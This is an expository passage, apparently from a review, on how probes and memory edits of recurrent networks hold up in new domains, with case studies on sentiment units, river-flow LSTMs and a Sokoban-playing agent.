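Zhang and colleagues also trained probes on one dataset and tested them on another. They set a threshold that should have given 5 percent false alarms, but in one direction of transfer it gave 55.0 to 79.5 percent. Moving the threshold lowered false alarms to between 4.2 and 5.1 percent, which looks like a changed offset, as in office B. But at that rate the probes detected on average only 6.4 to 14.4 percent of the unsafe requests, compared with 34.4 to 88.9 percent for probes trained on the target dataset. The transferred probes' AUROC was 0.48 to 0.67. They mostly no longer tracked the variable, as in office A, and correcting the false alarms hid this. The corrected rate was also bound to look good, because the researchers measured it on the same harmless examples they had used to choose the new threshold.

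The reverse mistake is to conclude that a variable has been lost when only the probe's scores have shifted. *Latent Undertow* (2026) tests probes on datasets left out of their training. A non-linear probe had an average AUROC of 0.844 within datasets but only 0.747 when the examples were pooled. It still ranked examples well within each dataset, but its scores were not comparable across datasets. On several datasets, all five types of probe failed badly at the fixed threshold, and on one of these datasets accuracy was below 3 percent. The paper attributes these failures to an extreme shift in the scores.

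*Latent Undertow* argues for keeping the probe's threshold fixed, because adjusting it for every dataset tests the probe and the adjustment together. A fixed threshold is right for a detector that someone will use without labels from the new domain. But researchers who want to find out what a memory direction tracks need scores with both the fixed and the adjusted thresholds.

Frozen probes on transformers seem less likely to work in a new domain the more it differs from the training domain. Ben-Ami and colleagues report that their probes still ranked examples usefully on groups of datasets not used in training. *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right* (2025) found that probes for correct answers transferred well between two sets of mathematics problems but not reliably from logic to mathematics. *On Calibration of Large Language Models* (2026) also reports reasonable transfer within a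 domain and inconsistent transfer across domains. Probes could do worse on recurrent networks because errors in a recurrent memory can build up from step to step, as they did in the LSTMs that counted letters.

A probe refitted in the new domain is weak evidence that the reading holds there, because a probe can succeed even when the network has learned nothing. In *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026) simulated a feed-forward network with random weights whose inputs were scrambled functions of a two-dimensional position. Once the network had about 100 units, a linear probe recovered the position almost perfectly. Keeping the probe's original weights in the new domain is a harder test, but it isn't decisive either, because in very wide random networks the probe also extrapolated well to positions outside its training range.

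### Repeating the intervention

The best way to test whether the network still uses the variable is to copy values between two runs from the new domain. Copying a value from the first office into a run from office B would introduce the offset as a second change, because a value that stood for 50 people in the first office would stand for only 20 in office B. The two runs should also match in time of day and temperature.

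In office A, copying the count from an hour with 40 more people raises the forecast by 8 kW in the morning and not at all in the afternoon, which gives the average of 4 kW. The afternoon result resembles office C's but has a different cause. In office A's afternoon, the direction holds nearly the same value in both runs, so copying changes nothing, but pushing the memory along that direction would still raise the forecast. In office C, pushing would have no effect either. Researchers therefore need the tracking results to interpret the intervention.

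Office D shows why the intervention's result must also be compared with actual electricity use. Copying raises the forecast by 8 kW there, as in the first office, and nothing inside the network indicates that this is now a mistake. The researchers must check in the building itself how 40 more people affect electricity use.

A simpler check covers only the last step of the network's computation, from hidden values to action scores. Lee, van Baar and colleagues (2019), in *Analysis of the contribution and temporal dependency of LSTM layers*, multiplied each hidden value by its output weight in an LSTM that tilts a maze to guide a ball to the center. Fewer than 10 percent of the cells supplied half of the winning action's score, and some contributed only when the ball was in a particular ring. The researchers trained the network in simulation and then retrained it on a real maze before taking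 these measurements, so the results can't show whether the cells kept the roles they had in simulation. This is why step 3 leaves the weights unchanged.

Controls matter as much in the new domain as in the original. In unfamiliar conditions, almost any change to a network's memory may disturb its forecast. Pushing the memory in random directions, by the same distance as the targeted change, would test for this.

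The seventh step is necessary because networks that perform equally well in training can behave differently in new conditions. *Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks* (2026) found several internal solutions to the same task, although one group of units stayed largely the same across training runs. *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) produced unusual solutions by penalizing each new network if its activity was linearly related to that of earlier networks. The resulting networks encoded the task variables less linearly, and some did better than ordinary networks in difficult new conditions. The network that handles a new domain best could therefore have the lowest linear-probe accuracy.

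### The sentiment unit

Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017) found the best-known memory unit that researchers have tested on new kinds of text. In *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, they trained an LSTM variant with 4,096 units, without sentiment labels, to predict the next byte in 82 million Amazon product reviews, about 38 billion bytes in all. They then ran the network on labeled reviews, fitted classifiers to its final cell state, and noticed that one unit had an unusually large weight in them.

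On IMDB film reviews, the unit's final values form two clearly separate groups, one for positive reviews and one for negative. A threshold on this unit classified 92.30 percent of the test reviews correctly, compared with 92.88 percent for a classifier that used all 4,096 units. Radford and colleagues concluded that the unit held almost all of the network's information about sentiment.

The network had learned from product reviews, so film reviews were a new domain. Its weights stayed fixed, but the researchers fitted the threshold on IMDB. A probe on one unit has only a scale and an offset, so fitting it again amounts to recalibrating it, whereas the classifier on all units is a refitted probe.

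In *On Interpretability and Feature Representations*, Donnelly and Roegiest (2019) made the same comparison on four datasets, using the original network and their own training and test splits. They also refitted the classifier without the sentiment unit. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Reviews | Sentiment unit alone | All units | All except the sentiment unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Products, sentences (CR) | 88.33 | 91.38 | 90.72 |
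| Films, sentences (MR) | 84.52 | 87.52 | 86.96 |
| Films, sentences (SST) | 88.52 | 91.76 | 91.87 |
| Films, full reviews (IMDB) | 91.46 | 92.28 | 91.77 |

The product sentences come from Amazon and almost certainly overlap with the network's training data, so they can serve as the old domain. On these sentences, the unit alone scores about three points lower than the full state, and the gap is nearly the same on sentences about films. This is good evidence that the unit tracks sentiment in film reviews as well as in product reviews, though its scale or offset may differ between the two.

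The last column makes Radford and colleagues' conclusion look too strong. Without the sentiment unit, accuracy falls by less than one point, and on SST it rises slightly. Donnelly and Roegiest also fitted 1,000 classifiers on SST, each to 100 randomly drawn units, and most of them beat the sentiment unit. Comparing 100 units with one is uneven, but they also tested every unit alone and found some that rivaled the sentiment unit. Information about sentiment is therefore spread widely over the memory.

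Donnelly and Roegiest deleted the unit only from the classifier's inputs. The unit was still active when the network ran, so the result can't show whether the network's next-byte predictions depend on the unit.

Radford and colleagues tested that dependence by letting the network write reviews while they held the unit at +1 or −1. The printed samples are mostly positive at +1 and mostly negative at −1. Because the edit works in both directions, it is good evidence that the unit has a causal role. But they give only examples, without a score, and don't report a control in which they held other units fixed. Some of the negative samples also contain praise, which they think may reflect the training data, where five-star reviews outnumber one-star reviews more than five to one.

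### Last words, restaurants and tweets

A unit that seems to track the sentiment of a review may instead track the sentiment of the latest words. Radford and colleagues describe their unit as a running estimate of local sentiment, and they suspect that the network's state reflects mainly the last few sentences of a long text. To separate these readings, Donnelly and Roegiest added the word "Wonderful" to the end of every test review. The accuracy of a classifier using the final state of all units fell from 91.76 to 52.17 percent on SST. On the much longer IMDB reviews, one added word lowered accuracy by about a point, but ten lowered it to 50.30 percent. A classifier using the average state over the whole review still scored 89.13 percent on SST and 89.73 percent on IMDB.

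Donnelly and Roegiest fitted these classifiers on unaltered reviews and kept them frozen for the altered ones. But they report only accuracy, which could fall either because the state no longer tracks sentiment or because the scores have shifted. Adding the same word to every review might raise all the scores by a similar amount. Negative reviews would then still score lower than positive ones, and a new threshold would restore most of the accuracy. An AUROC for the altered reviews would show which happened, and a separate one for the sentiment unit would show whether it behaves like the rest of the state.

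The network's advantage disappears on text that is less like product reviews. On Yelp reviews of businesses, a classifier using the network's full state reached 95.22 percent accuracy, slightly below the 95.64 percent of a linear classifier that used only words and short phrases. Radford and colleagues point out that hospitality and location matter in Yelp reviews but hardly appear in product reviews. OpenAI's announcement of the work, *Unsupervised sentiment neuron* (2017), also acknowledges that the model performs worse as the text diverges from reviews.

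Tweets are even further away. Duppada, Jain and Hiray (2018), in *SeerNet at SemEval-2018 Task 1*, predicted how positive or negative a tweet's writer felt. Predictions from models fitted to the network's 4,096 values had a correlation of 0.714 with human ratings, compared with 0.823 for models fitted to 141 features from sentiment word lists, which need no network. The comparison uses the whole state and newly fitted models, so it can't show whether the sentiment unit kept tracking sentiment on a different scale or failed on tweets.

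There is encouraging but limited evidence that a sentiment unit reappears when a network is trained from different random starting weights. Donnelly and Roegiest trained their own network and again found a strongly predictive unit, as Nvidia had in an earlier reproduction. In both networks, the unit had the opposite sign from the original. Researchers therefore have to find the unit again in each network and determine whether high values indicate positive or negative sentiment.

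None of these studies fixed a threshold on product reviews and applied it unchanged to films, businesses or tweets, and none reported the single unit's accuracy on Yelp or on tweets. None repeated the intervention outside product reviews. Researchers could do so by giving the network the first half of a film review or a tweet, setting the unit to a value typical of positive or negative texts of that kind, and having readers who don't know the setting rate the continuations. As a control, they could hold randomly chosen units at equally extreme values. If the unit tracked sentiment in tweets but the continuations didn't change, it would be like the count in office C.

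### How units and decoders change between kinds of text

Other work compares all the units of a network across domains without naming a variable in advance. Rethmeier, Saxena and Augenstein (2019), in *TX-Ray*, trained an LSTM with 1,500 units on Wikipedia articles and ran it unchanged on IMDB reviews. For each word, they recorded which unit had the highest activation. Every unit thus gets a list of words with shares that add up to 1. They compared a unit's shares p on Wikipedia with its shares q on IMDB by the Hellinger distance:

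```
H = √( ½ Σ (√p_w − √q_w)² )
```

The sum runs over all words w. The distance is 0 for identical lists and 1 for lists with no word in common. If a unit's list is half "no" and half "but" on Wikipedia and only "no" on IMDB, the distance is 0.54.

On the reviews, 1,323 of the 1,500 units were "alive", meaning they still had the highest activation for some words. Rethmeier and colleagues take this as a sign of broad transfer, since the figure on Wikipedia was 1,335. But a unit can stay alive even if the words it responds to change completely. Unit 637 responded to very different words in the two domains. Unit 1360 responded to "no" in both, and in the reviews it also responded to "but" and various film terms.

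It is hard to tell from the distance whether a unit tracks something different in the new domain. The weights were the same in both domains, so a unit's list can change simply because the reviews contain different words. Even a unit that tracked disagreement perfectly would have a large distance if Wikipedia authors and film reviewers expressed disagreement in different words. A unit could also have a small distance because it responds to the same words in both domains, even if their meaning has changed. The method is useful for finding units to test more closely, but testing whether they track a specific variable still requires labels for that variable.

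Rethmeier and colleagues then trained the network further to classify the reviews, and removed groups of units. The 20 most active units produced 83 percent of the recorded activation, but removing them lowered the test score by only 1.43 percent. Removing 85 units that had become active only during this extra training, and that produced 3 percent of the activation, lowered it by 3.87 percent. Although the second group is larger, the result suggests that how strongly a unit responds is not a reliable measure of its importance in a new domain.

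Retraining can also change what the memory retains about earlier input. In *Understanding Recurrent Neural State Using Memory Signatures*, Koppula, Sim and Chin (2018) trained decoders to identify, from the memory, the character a network had read one step ago, two steps ago and so on. They call the resulting table of accuracies a memory signature. An LSTM trained on Shakespeare had a perplexity of 6.79 on newspaper text, which is about the uncertainty of choosing among 6.79 equally likely characters. After further training on 5 percent of the newspaper data, its perplexity fell to 4.11, compared with 3.44 for a network trained on the newspaper from the start. Its signature also came to resemble the newspaper network's, with weaker memory for letters such as k, l and m.

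The decoders in this study are refitted probes, usually with at least as many parameters as the recurrent layer. The signatures therefore show how much a new decoder can recover, but not whether the network still stores a letter in the same way. Applying the Shakespeare decoders unchanged to the retrained network would test that.

*Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) made this kind of comparison for transformers. It applied safety probes from base models to further-trained versions in four model families. The probes kept similar accuracy, and the angle between the old and new models' safety directions poorly predicted whether they would. The study also recommends comparing every probe with a baseline that uses only the text. The probes clearly beat that baseline on one set of prompts, but their advantage was much weaker on another.

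## River models in new basins, drought and warming

River models are a good test of memory readings because the variables are physical. A basin holds some amount of snow, soil water and groundwater whether or not a network represents them. Because water is conserved, researchers can work out roughly how a correct forecast would respond to extra snow or rain. The new domains are also ones that forecasters face in practice: rivers without gauges, droughts longer than any in the training data, and warmer climates.

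Early work treated what the memory tracks as a reason to trust the forecasts. *Using LSTMs for climate change assessment studies on droughts and floods* (2019) cites the snow cell as a reason for confidence that LSTMs learn some of the physical process, and describes their transfer to unobserved locations as a proof of concept. Lees and colleagues make the reverse inference, expecting that a probe on the memory might work in unseen basins because LSTMs forecast well there. Neither inference is safe, because tracking and good forecasts can each occur without the other. Three large tests from late 2026 measure only forecasts, so they give only indirect evidence about the memory.

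### Rivers without gauges

Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *EvoBench*, sorted 162 US basins into six groups by attributes such as aridity, snow and size. They trained each model on five groups and tested it on the sixth, so the test basins were new to the model and unlike its training basins. The table gives the median Nash–Sutcliffe efficiency, which is 1 for a perfect forecast.

| Model | Basins seen in training | Held-out basins |
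|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 0.674 | 0.484 |
| GRU | 0.665 | 0.499 |
| Entity-aware LSTM | 0.633 | 0.529 |
| HBV, a conventional model | 0.482 | 0.416 |

The LSTM loses 0.191 and the entity-aware LSTM only 0.105, which makes the weaker model in familiar basins the stronger one in new basins. The two differ in how they handle a basin's fixed attributes. An ordinary LSTM receives the attributes with each day's weather, and they affect every gate. In the entity-aware version they set only the input gate. With a for the attributes:

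```
i = sigmoid(W a + b)
```

The gate therefore has the same value every day in a given basin. This design may transfer better because unfamiliar attributes can't directly change how long a cell holds its contents. In an ordinary LSTM, unfamiliar attributes might lower a forget gate from 0.98 to 0.95, which would shorten the cell's memory from about 50 days to about 20. A cell that tracked snow all winter in one basin would lose that information before spring in another. Sun and colleagues didn't examine the gates, so this is only a possible explanation. They also don't report how much the results of this test varied across random starting weights.

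In the entity-aware design, if a basin's attributes bring a cell's input gate close to 0, almost nothing enters that cell, whatever the weather. Someone who can read snow from a single cell in one mountain range could therefore find that cell empty in another. Researchers can check for this easily, because the gate's value depends only on the attributes.

In *Basin2Vec*, Talha, Liu and colleagues (2026) changed the description of the basin and kept the rest of the forecasting model the same. They trained an encoder on gridded climate and landscape data from 9,067 basins, without any river flow, to produce a vector for each basin. This vector then replaced 27 standard attributes. These are the median efficiencies for an LSTM:

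| Basin description | Same basins, later years | Held-out basins |
|---|---|---|
| Standard attributes | 0.747 | 0.071 |
| Basin2Vec vector | 0.782 | 0.460 |

The paper's headline result is a score on unseen basins 3.5 times that of the strongest alternative. For the LSTM, that alternative is another learned description, which scored 0.132. The ratio is large mainly because the alternatives scored so low. In EvoBench, an LSTM given 18 ordinary attributes scored 0.484 in held-out basins. The entity-aware LSTM scored 0.529, slightly above 0.524, the best Basin2Vec result for any network design. The basins and periods differ, so the scores can't be used to rank the methods, but 0.071 seems an unusually weak baseline. The encoder was also probably trained on some data from the held-out basins, since Talha and colleagues mention excluding them only from the training on river flow.

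The fall from 0.747 to 0.071 is still informative because a network can predict well in familiar basins just by recognizing them. Twenty-seven numbers are more than enough to identify each of 671 basins, so the network can learn each basin's typical behavior and reproduce it in later years. This does not help it predict a new basin.

### Two years without rain

One way to test a model's water stores is to remove precipitation from its input. *Capabilities of Deep Learning Models on Learning Physical Relationships* (2021) did this with an LSTM trained on daily precipitation and temperature in a snow-dominated watershed. Without precipitation, the network still produced low flow in winter and high flow in the melting season, and it responded to warmer and colder conditions much as it had with precipitation.

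This network evidently produced a melt season from temperature alone, even though there was no snow. We would expect this if its memory held something like the running average of temperature that can be mistaken for a snow cell. The result shows that good forecasts in a snowy basin are weak evidence that a network tracks snow. It doesn't refute the interpretation of Kratzert and colleagues' cell 4, where precipitation had the largest positive influence, because that cell belonged to a different network.

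In *HydroTuring*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) built 37 such experiments, each with a pass mark based on physics. They call the experiments "probes", but these use only a model's inputs and outputs, not its memory. One of the 32 models they tested is an LSTM with publicly released weights, from the line of models behind a global flood-forecasting system. It outputs only river flow, so they could score it on only 11 experiments, of which it passed five.

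In one failure, the LSTM received two years of weather without rain and kept predicting about 0.3 mm of runoff a day, with almost no decline. Runoff should have declined, because a draining store releases less water as it empties. The total volume, roughly 220 mm, is possible, since the simulated catchment's soil can hold 320 mm. Li and colleagues attribute the constant flow to a minimum that the network learned from its training basins.

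An invented basin shows how a network could learn such a minimum and still seem to track groundwater. Suppose every storm refills a quick store and a groundwater store to the same levels, and t days later they supply these flows:

```
quick store:   e^(−t/20)
groundwater:   0.5 × e^(−t/300)
```

No dry spell in the training data lasts longer than 20 days. Groundwater barely falls in that time, so a network can track the quick store alone and add a constant 0.48 for the rest. We then fit a linear probe for groundwater to the network's one useful cell. On the training data, the probe's output has a correlation of about 0.99 with true groundwater, because both stores fall together after every storm.

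| Days without rain | True groundwater flow | Frozen probe | True total flow | Network's forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.50 | 1.48 |
| 10 | 0.48 | 0.48 | 1.09 | 1.09 |
| 20 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.84 | 0.85 |
| 200 | 0.26 | 0.45 | 0.26 | 0.48 |
| 730 | 0.04 | 0.45 | 0.04 | 0.48 |

Within the training range, the forecast is accurate and the probe is nearly perfect. In a long drought, the forecast and the probe's reading stay level while the river dries up. The network never modeled groundwater storage, and only a dry spell longer than those in training could reveal that.

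Real basins show a similar error. In Sun and colleagues' larger set of 1,139 basins, the LSTM overestimated low flows in arid basins by about 219 percent and underestimated peaks by about 30 percent. The conventional model did better on the arid low flows, so the weather data contain enough information for better estimates than the LSTM's. In the smaller set, training three times as often on arid and snowy basins raised the LSTM's efficiency in arid basins from 0.381 to 0.473. Giving more weight to days of low flow didn't help. Networks that differed only in their random starting weights overestimated arid low flows by 8 to 130 percent, so a drought test on a single network is weak evidence about the design.

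The networks of Kratzert and colleagues and of Lees and colleagues can't track a long drought, because they compute each day's flow from only the preceding 365 days. After a full year without rain, their cells hold the same values in the second year of a drought as in the fifth if temperatures and the other inputs are the same, so no cell can record how far groundwater has fallen since the drought began. The LSTM in EvoBench uses only 180 days, so by June its input no longer includes the snowfall of early November. This may contribute to its low efficiency of 0.47 in snow-dominated basins.

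The released flood model did pass a direct test of memory: it predicted 16.4 mm more runoff when the same 60 mm storm fell on a wet catchment than on a dry one. By the state argument, the network must have been in different memory states before the storm, and the difference changed its output in the right direction. This is good evidence that the network uses some record of earlier wetness. It doesn't show which cells hold that record or whether the record separates soil water from groundwater.

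### Warmer air and fixed attributes

*Distinct hydrologic response patterns and trends worldwide revealed by physics-embedded learning* (2025) cites a sensitivity analysis by Wi and Steinschneider on the need for physical constraints in deep-learning river projections under warming.

Li and colleagues tested the released flood model by raising or lowering the air temperature by 3 °C while keeping precipitation the same. Warmer air can take up more water, so runoff should fall. They required runoff to fall by at least 0.10 mm for every extra millimeter of evaporative demand. The LSTM's runoff changed in the right direction in all five runs, but the change was too small in three of them. In the run they report in detail, the change was 0.088 mm per millimeter, compared with 0.20 for a simple reference model that conserves water exactly.

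The response became stronger when they also updated the climate attributes to match the warmer weather. A change in forecast flow Q therefore has two parts, with x for the daily weather and a for the attributes:

```
change in Q  ≈  (∂Q/∂x × change in x)  +  (∂Q/∂a × change in a)
```

Warming only the daily weather leaves a basin's climate attributes unchanged. These attributes never change within a basin during training, so the network can learn their effect only by comparing basins. It may have learned that warm basins have less runoff than cold ones, but warm basins also differ in vegetation, soil and much else, so the climate attributes would partly be a proxy for those differences.

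Both ways of running the experiment are open to question. If the attributes stay fixed, the model gets warm weather for a basin still described as cold on average. Updating them assumes that a basin that warms by three degrees will behave like one that has always been that warm. *Using LSTMs for climate change assessment studies on droughts and floods* criticizes the usual practice of calibrating a model on one basin's past, because a changing climate also changes the basin. This supports updating the attributes, but vegetation and soils may take decades to adjust to the new climate, if they adjust at all.

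If a soil-moisture probe of the memory cells gave drier readings in the warmer run only after the researcher updated the basin attributes, the cells would reflect what the network learned from differences between basins, not a running balance of rain and evaporation. Researchers could check this by comparing the probe's readings with and without the updated attributes.

Another experiment tested snow more directly by turning precipitation that would have fallen as snow into rain. Total runoff should have stayed within 5 percent of the rain, but the LSTM's runoff was 8.4 percent lower. A model with an explicit snow store did much worse, with runoff 34.8 percent lower, so failing this test doesn't show that a network lacks a snow variable.

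### An average catchment with substitute inputs

Most of the experiments in HydroTuring use one invented catchment and generated weather that matches no real basin, a serious limit that Li and colleagues acknowledge. The experiments also don't supply some inputs the flood model needs, such as net radiation and surface pressure, so the researchers derived substitutes from the weather they had. They took the catchment attributes from the first year of generated weather or set them to the training average. The verdicts therefore apply to the released weights with these substitutes, not to the full forecasting system.

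The network may fail because it learned the wrong physics or because it received a combination of inputs unlike any in its training. The values substituted for missing attributes can greatly affect the results. In an early evaluation of another model, one reasonable substitute for a missing seasonality attribute cut the relative variability of runoff from 1.1 to 0.07 and changed two verdicts. The pass thresholds are also conventions, and 0.088 is close to 0.10.

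The worst numerical failure is probably the least relevant to the memory. Runoff differed by 73.8 percent of precipitation between hourly and daily versions of the same weather, because the network has no input for the length of a time step and treats an hourly rate as a daily amount. This is a hazard for users, but it doesn't show whether the network tracks water correctly at the daily steps it was built for.

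Conventional models also fail often. They passed 76 percent of the experiments that applied to them, compared with 74 percent for the seven AI-based models. Five of those seven are versions of one network at different stages of training. All five conserve water by design, but each failed between two and six experiments. In four of the five, a wetter catchment didn't produce enough extra runoff from a storm, so a memory cell built to act as a water store can still have the wrong effect on the river.

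The LSTM couldn't be scored on most of the water-budget experiments because it doesn't output the amounts of water stored. A probe could partly fill this gap. Researchers could add 10 mm of snowfall during a long freeze and check whether the estimate from a snow probe with fixed weights rises by 10 mm, stays there until the thaw and then falls as the forecast flow increases. Because the correct answer is known, this single run would test whether the activations track snow and hint at whether the model uses that information in its forecast.

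### The soil probe in an unseen basin

Lees and colleagues proposed the most direct test of the memory in a new domain, which is to fit the probe's weights on some basins and apply them to basins that neither the LSTM nor the probe has seen. EvoBench, Basin2Vec and HydroTuring do not include this test, because none of them examines cell states.

The test would be worth running in two stages. In the first, the LSTM trains on every basin but the probe is fitted on only some of them. In the second, neither the LSTM nor the probe is fitted on the test basins. If the probe works in the first stage and fails in the second, the LSTM's memory behaves differently in basins it hasn't trained on. If the probe fails in the first stage, its weights were too closely fitted to particular basins. Holding out whole groups of similar basins, as in EvoBench, would make both stages harder than holding out basins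 at random.

In a new basin, the shared linear probe will probably be least reliable for the soil's average wetness, which it already got wrong in familiar basins. Lees and colleagues could correct this by giving each catchment its own constant, but a new basin has no such constant until someone measures its soil. Without it, the probe might correctly show when the soil is wetter than usual but still be wrong about how wet it is. That could be enough for a drought warning, but not for working out how much water the soil still holds.

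### Correcting the memory from the river

Forecasters often use recent measurements to correct a model's internal state, which they call data assimilation. Jamaat, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Update hydrological states or meteorological forcings?*, applied it to an LSTM with 256 memory cells in 531 US basins. They didn't write measured snow or soil water into the cells. Instead they searched for the cell state and hidden state that would have made the network's output match the measured flow over five days:

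```
c', h'  =  the values of c and h that minimize
           the error in flow over the five days
```

The search follows the gradient of the error. The edits that corrected an LSTM's grammar in mid-sentence worked similarly, but they used the error from a probe, whereas this search uses the error in the network's own output. The procedure repeats the search for 20 windows, covering 100 days, and then forecasts the next day. Median efficiency rose from 0.74 to 0.82, and forecasts improved in 74 percent of basins. Supplying the previous day's measured flow as an extra input gave a slightly higher median efficiency of 0.84.

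The improvement confirms that the memory strongly affects the forecast and that its usual contents could be better. It is much weaker evidence about what any cell represents. Each window has five measured flows, but the search can change 512 values, so many different corrections would fit. Jamaat and colleagues think that the LSTM's many adjustable values make it prone to overfitting. They had a related problem with a model that has only five named water stores, whose corrected values depended on whether they also adjusted the precipitation.

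Two further experiments could use this method to test a probe's reading of snow in the network's memory. Researchers could apply a snow probe with fixed weights before and after each correction and compare both results with snow measurements not used in the correction. If the corrections consistently brought the decoded snow closer to the measured snow, the river data would in effect confirm the reading. Researchers could also move the memory along the probe's direction until the decoded snow matches the snow measured on 1 April. If the network uses that direction to represent snow, its forecasts for the melt should improve, while moves of the same size in random directions should not help.

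### Two states for one catchment

A network with 256 cells has far more memory than seems necessary to model a single river. *Effective catchment hydrologic representations are low-dimensional but interaction-dependent* reports that a second cell raised the median score of its single-basin LSTMs from 0.81 to about 0.88, and that further cells hardly helped. Basins with heavy snow could gain a little from a third state, with the score rising from 0.90 to 0.93 in one comparison.

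A basin can store water as snow, soil moisture and groundwater, so a two-cell network that predicts its flow well must combine some of these stores or leave at least one out. We should therefore expect a cell to correlate with several stores, as cells in the ten-cell networks did, and a strong correlation with one store doesn't show that the cell tracks only that store. This is another reason to look for a few directions in the whole memory instead of assigning a store to each cell.

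Reading cells in isolation can also mislead because they affect each other. The study built networks from units that conserve water and let one unit's gates depend on another's contents, so what a unit releases depends partly on what another holds, even though no water passes between them. Networks of this kind with at most two states scored 0.87, while networks with up to five states but no information sharing scored 0.85.

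A unit's label may also become wrong during training. Some of the networks started with a unit already trained to follow snow. Further training on river flow could change what that unit did, and the study warns against treating it as a literal snow store afterwards. The warning applies even more strongly to an ordinary LSTM, whose cells start with no physical meaning.

The low number of states applies to familiar conditions. The test days came from the same 27 years as the training days and had similar distributions of flow. A network can merge two stores without losing accuracy as long as they rise and fall together, as they do in the invented basin with its 20-day dry spells. In a long drought or a winter without snow, the stores may separate for the first time, and two states may then be too few.

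## Game and navigation agents in unfamiliar settings

The river models' tests in new basins measured only forecasts. By contrast, researchers decoded a variable from the memory of a recurrent network that plays the puzzle game Sokoban, edited that variable to change the network's behavior, and ran the network on levels larger than any in its training.

### A memory at every square

In Sokoban, a player walks around a grid and pushes boxes onto targets. The player can't pull a box, so a box pushed into a corner stays there, and a single push can make the level unsolvable. It therefore helps to plan each box's route before moving any of them.

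In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) trained and studied a network with a design that Guez and colleagues introduced in 2019. The network learned by trial and error, without example solutions, on 900,000 levels, each 10 by 10 squares with four boxes. It earned 10 points for finishing a level and 1 for each box on a target, and lost 0.1 for every step.

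The network is a convolutional LSTM, an LSTM laid out on a grid. In each layer, every square of the board has its own hidden state and cell state, with 32 values each. The same weights update every square, using the values at that square and its neighbors. The network has three such layers and runs through them three times per move, so information passes through nine updates before each action. The top layer's output feeds back into the bottom layer on the next pass, and a summary of the whole grid lets distant squares influence each other quickly. Ordinary output layers then combine the top layer's hidden values from all the squares to choose up, down, left or right. The trained network solved 99.3 percent of ordinary test levels and 76.6 percent of a more difficult set.

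### Decoding where the boxes will go

Taufeeque and colleagues define a plan as a sequence of future actions. They count a plan as causally represented if a simple model can extract it from the memory and changing the memory changes the actions to match. The second condition rules out cases like the idle bracket cell.

Their main probe takes the 192 memory values at one square and predicts the direction in which a box will next leave that square, or that no box will. They fitted and scored it on hard levels, where pushing each box greedily to a target doesn't work. Its F1 score, which combines the share of its predictions that are right with the share of real cases it finds, was 86.4 out of 100. It predicted at least 90 percent of box moves 50 steps before they happened. Other probes predicted the direction in which the agent will next leave each square, which box it will move next and which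 target it will fill next.

Even if a probe can decode a plan from a network, the network may not be remembering that plan. The whole board is visible at every step, so the network could work out its plan again each time. Taufeeque and colleagues also trained a network without recurrence, and a probe for box directions scored 84.5 on it.

Better evidence that the recurrent network carries its plan forward comes from "thinking steps", during which it repeatedly receives the same board and its actions have no effect. Because the input doesn't change, any change in the plan must come from the memory. The decoded plan became longer and more accurate over these steps, and adding six of them at the start improved the solve rate by 4.7 percent.

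The agent also seems to create extra thinking time on its own. Early in a level, it sometimes walks in a circle without touching a box, although every step lowers its score. On hard levels, the probe's F1 averaged 51 at the start of these circles, compared with 68 at the same time steps elsewhere. It then rose by 0.96 points per step, compared with 0.60 outside the circles. When the researchers replaced each circle with an equal number of thinking steps, the agent followed the same path for at least the next 30 steps in at least 60 percent of levels. Most of the circles therefore probably serve the same purpose as extra thinking steps.

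### Steering a box with the probe

To test whether the network uses the decoded directions, Taufeeque and colleagues edited the memory so that the probe would predict a different one. With h for the activations that the probe reads, p for the probe's weights for the new direction and a for the strength of the edit, the new activations are:

```
h' = h + p × max(0, a − h·p) / |p|²
```

The product h·p is the probe's score for that direction. If the score is already above a, the edit changes nothing. Otherwise, the edit makes the smallest change that raises the score to a, which is to add a multiple of p. For example, if |p|² is 4, the score is 2 and a is 30, the edit adds 7p, which raises the score by 7 × 4 = 28, to 30. The researchers also set the scores for the other directions to 0.

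An edit that is too weak leaves the old plan in place, and one that is too strong makes the agent start to act at random. Several strengths were therefore tried for each probe, and the best one was kept. The average effect in the table is the percentage of edits after which the agent did what the edit called for.

| Probe | F1 | Strength a | Average effect | Best-case effect | Expected from three independent tries |
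|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Box directions | 86.4 | 30 | 49.3 | 82.5 | 87.0 |
| Agent directions | 72.3 | 10 | 7.1 | 20.7 | 19.8 |
| Next box | 74.2 | 40 | 5.5 | 15.1 | 15.6 |
| Next target | 54.3 | 30 | 4.6 | 13.2 | 13.2 |

The box-direction result is strong evidence of a causal role, since each edit was meant to produce a particular move that the network wasn't going to make. The other rows serve as a rough control, because the same kind of edit along those probes' directions rarely produced the intended behavior. This suggests that the effect doesn't come from simply disturbing the memory. Probe accuracy is again a poor guide to whether the network uses a variable, since the probe for the next box is slightly more accurate than the one for agent directions, but editing along its direction has a smaller effect.

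Taufeeque and colleagues noticed that the network seemed to resist edits that would leave a box stuck, such as pushing it against a wall it must later move away from. They therefore added the best-case measure, for which they test all three alternative directions and count a success if any works without trapping the box.

This measure is much more lenient, because three attempts succeed more often than one whatever causes the failures. The last column shows the expected success rate if each attempt worked independently at the average rate. For box directions it is 1 − 0.507³, or 87 percent. All four best-case scores are close to these figures, so random failures could explain them. The network may well resist harmful pushes, but these scores are no evidence of it. Separate success rates for harmful and harmless pushes would settle the question. Until then, 49.3 percent is the better summary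 of how reliably the probe can steer a box.

Some edits may fail because they change the memory at only one square. The memory at the other squares still holds the old route, which contradicts the edit. The effect of an edit can also be short-lived. On a nearly empty level, the researchers steered a box along a detour for four steps, and when they stopped, the network took a shorter route. Like the Sudoku model, this network receives the puzzle again at every step, so it can correct an edited memory.

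Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, studied the same kind of network at about the same time and also found that edits along a probe's direction could change the network's plan. According to Taufeeque and colleagues, they used 200 small handmade levels and only added p to the activations. In the example above, that edit would raise the score from 2 to only 6. Taufeeque and colleagues tested 24,000 cases on hard levels and found that they needed the adjustable version to get an effect there. The agreement between the two studies is encouraging, though they share an author and adapted some of the same probes.

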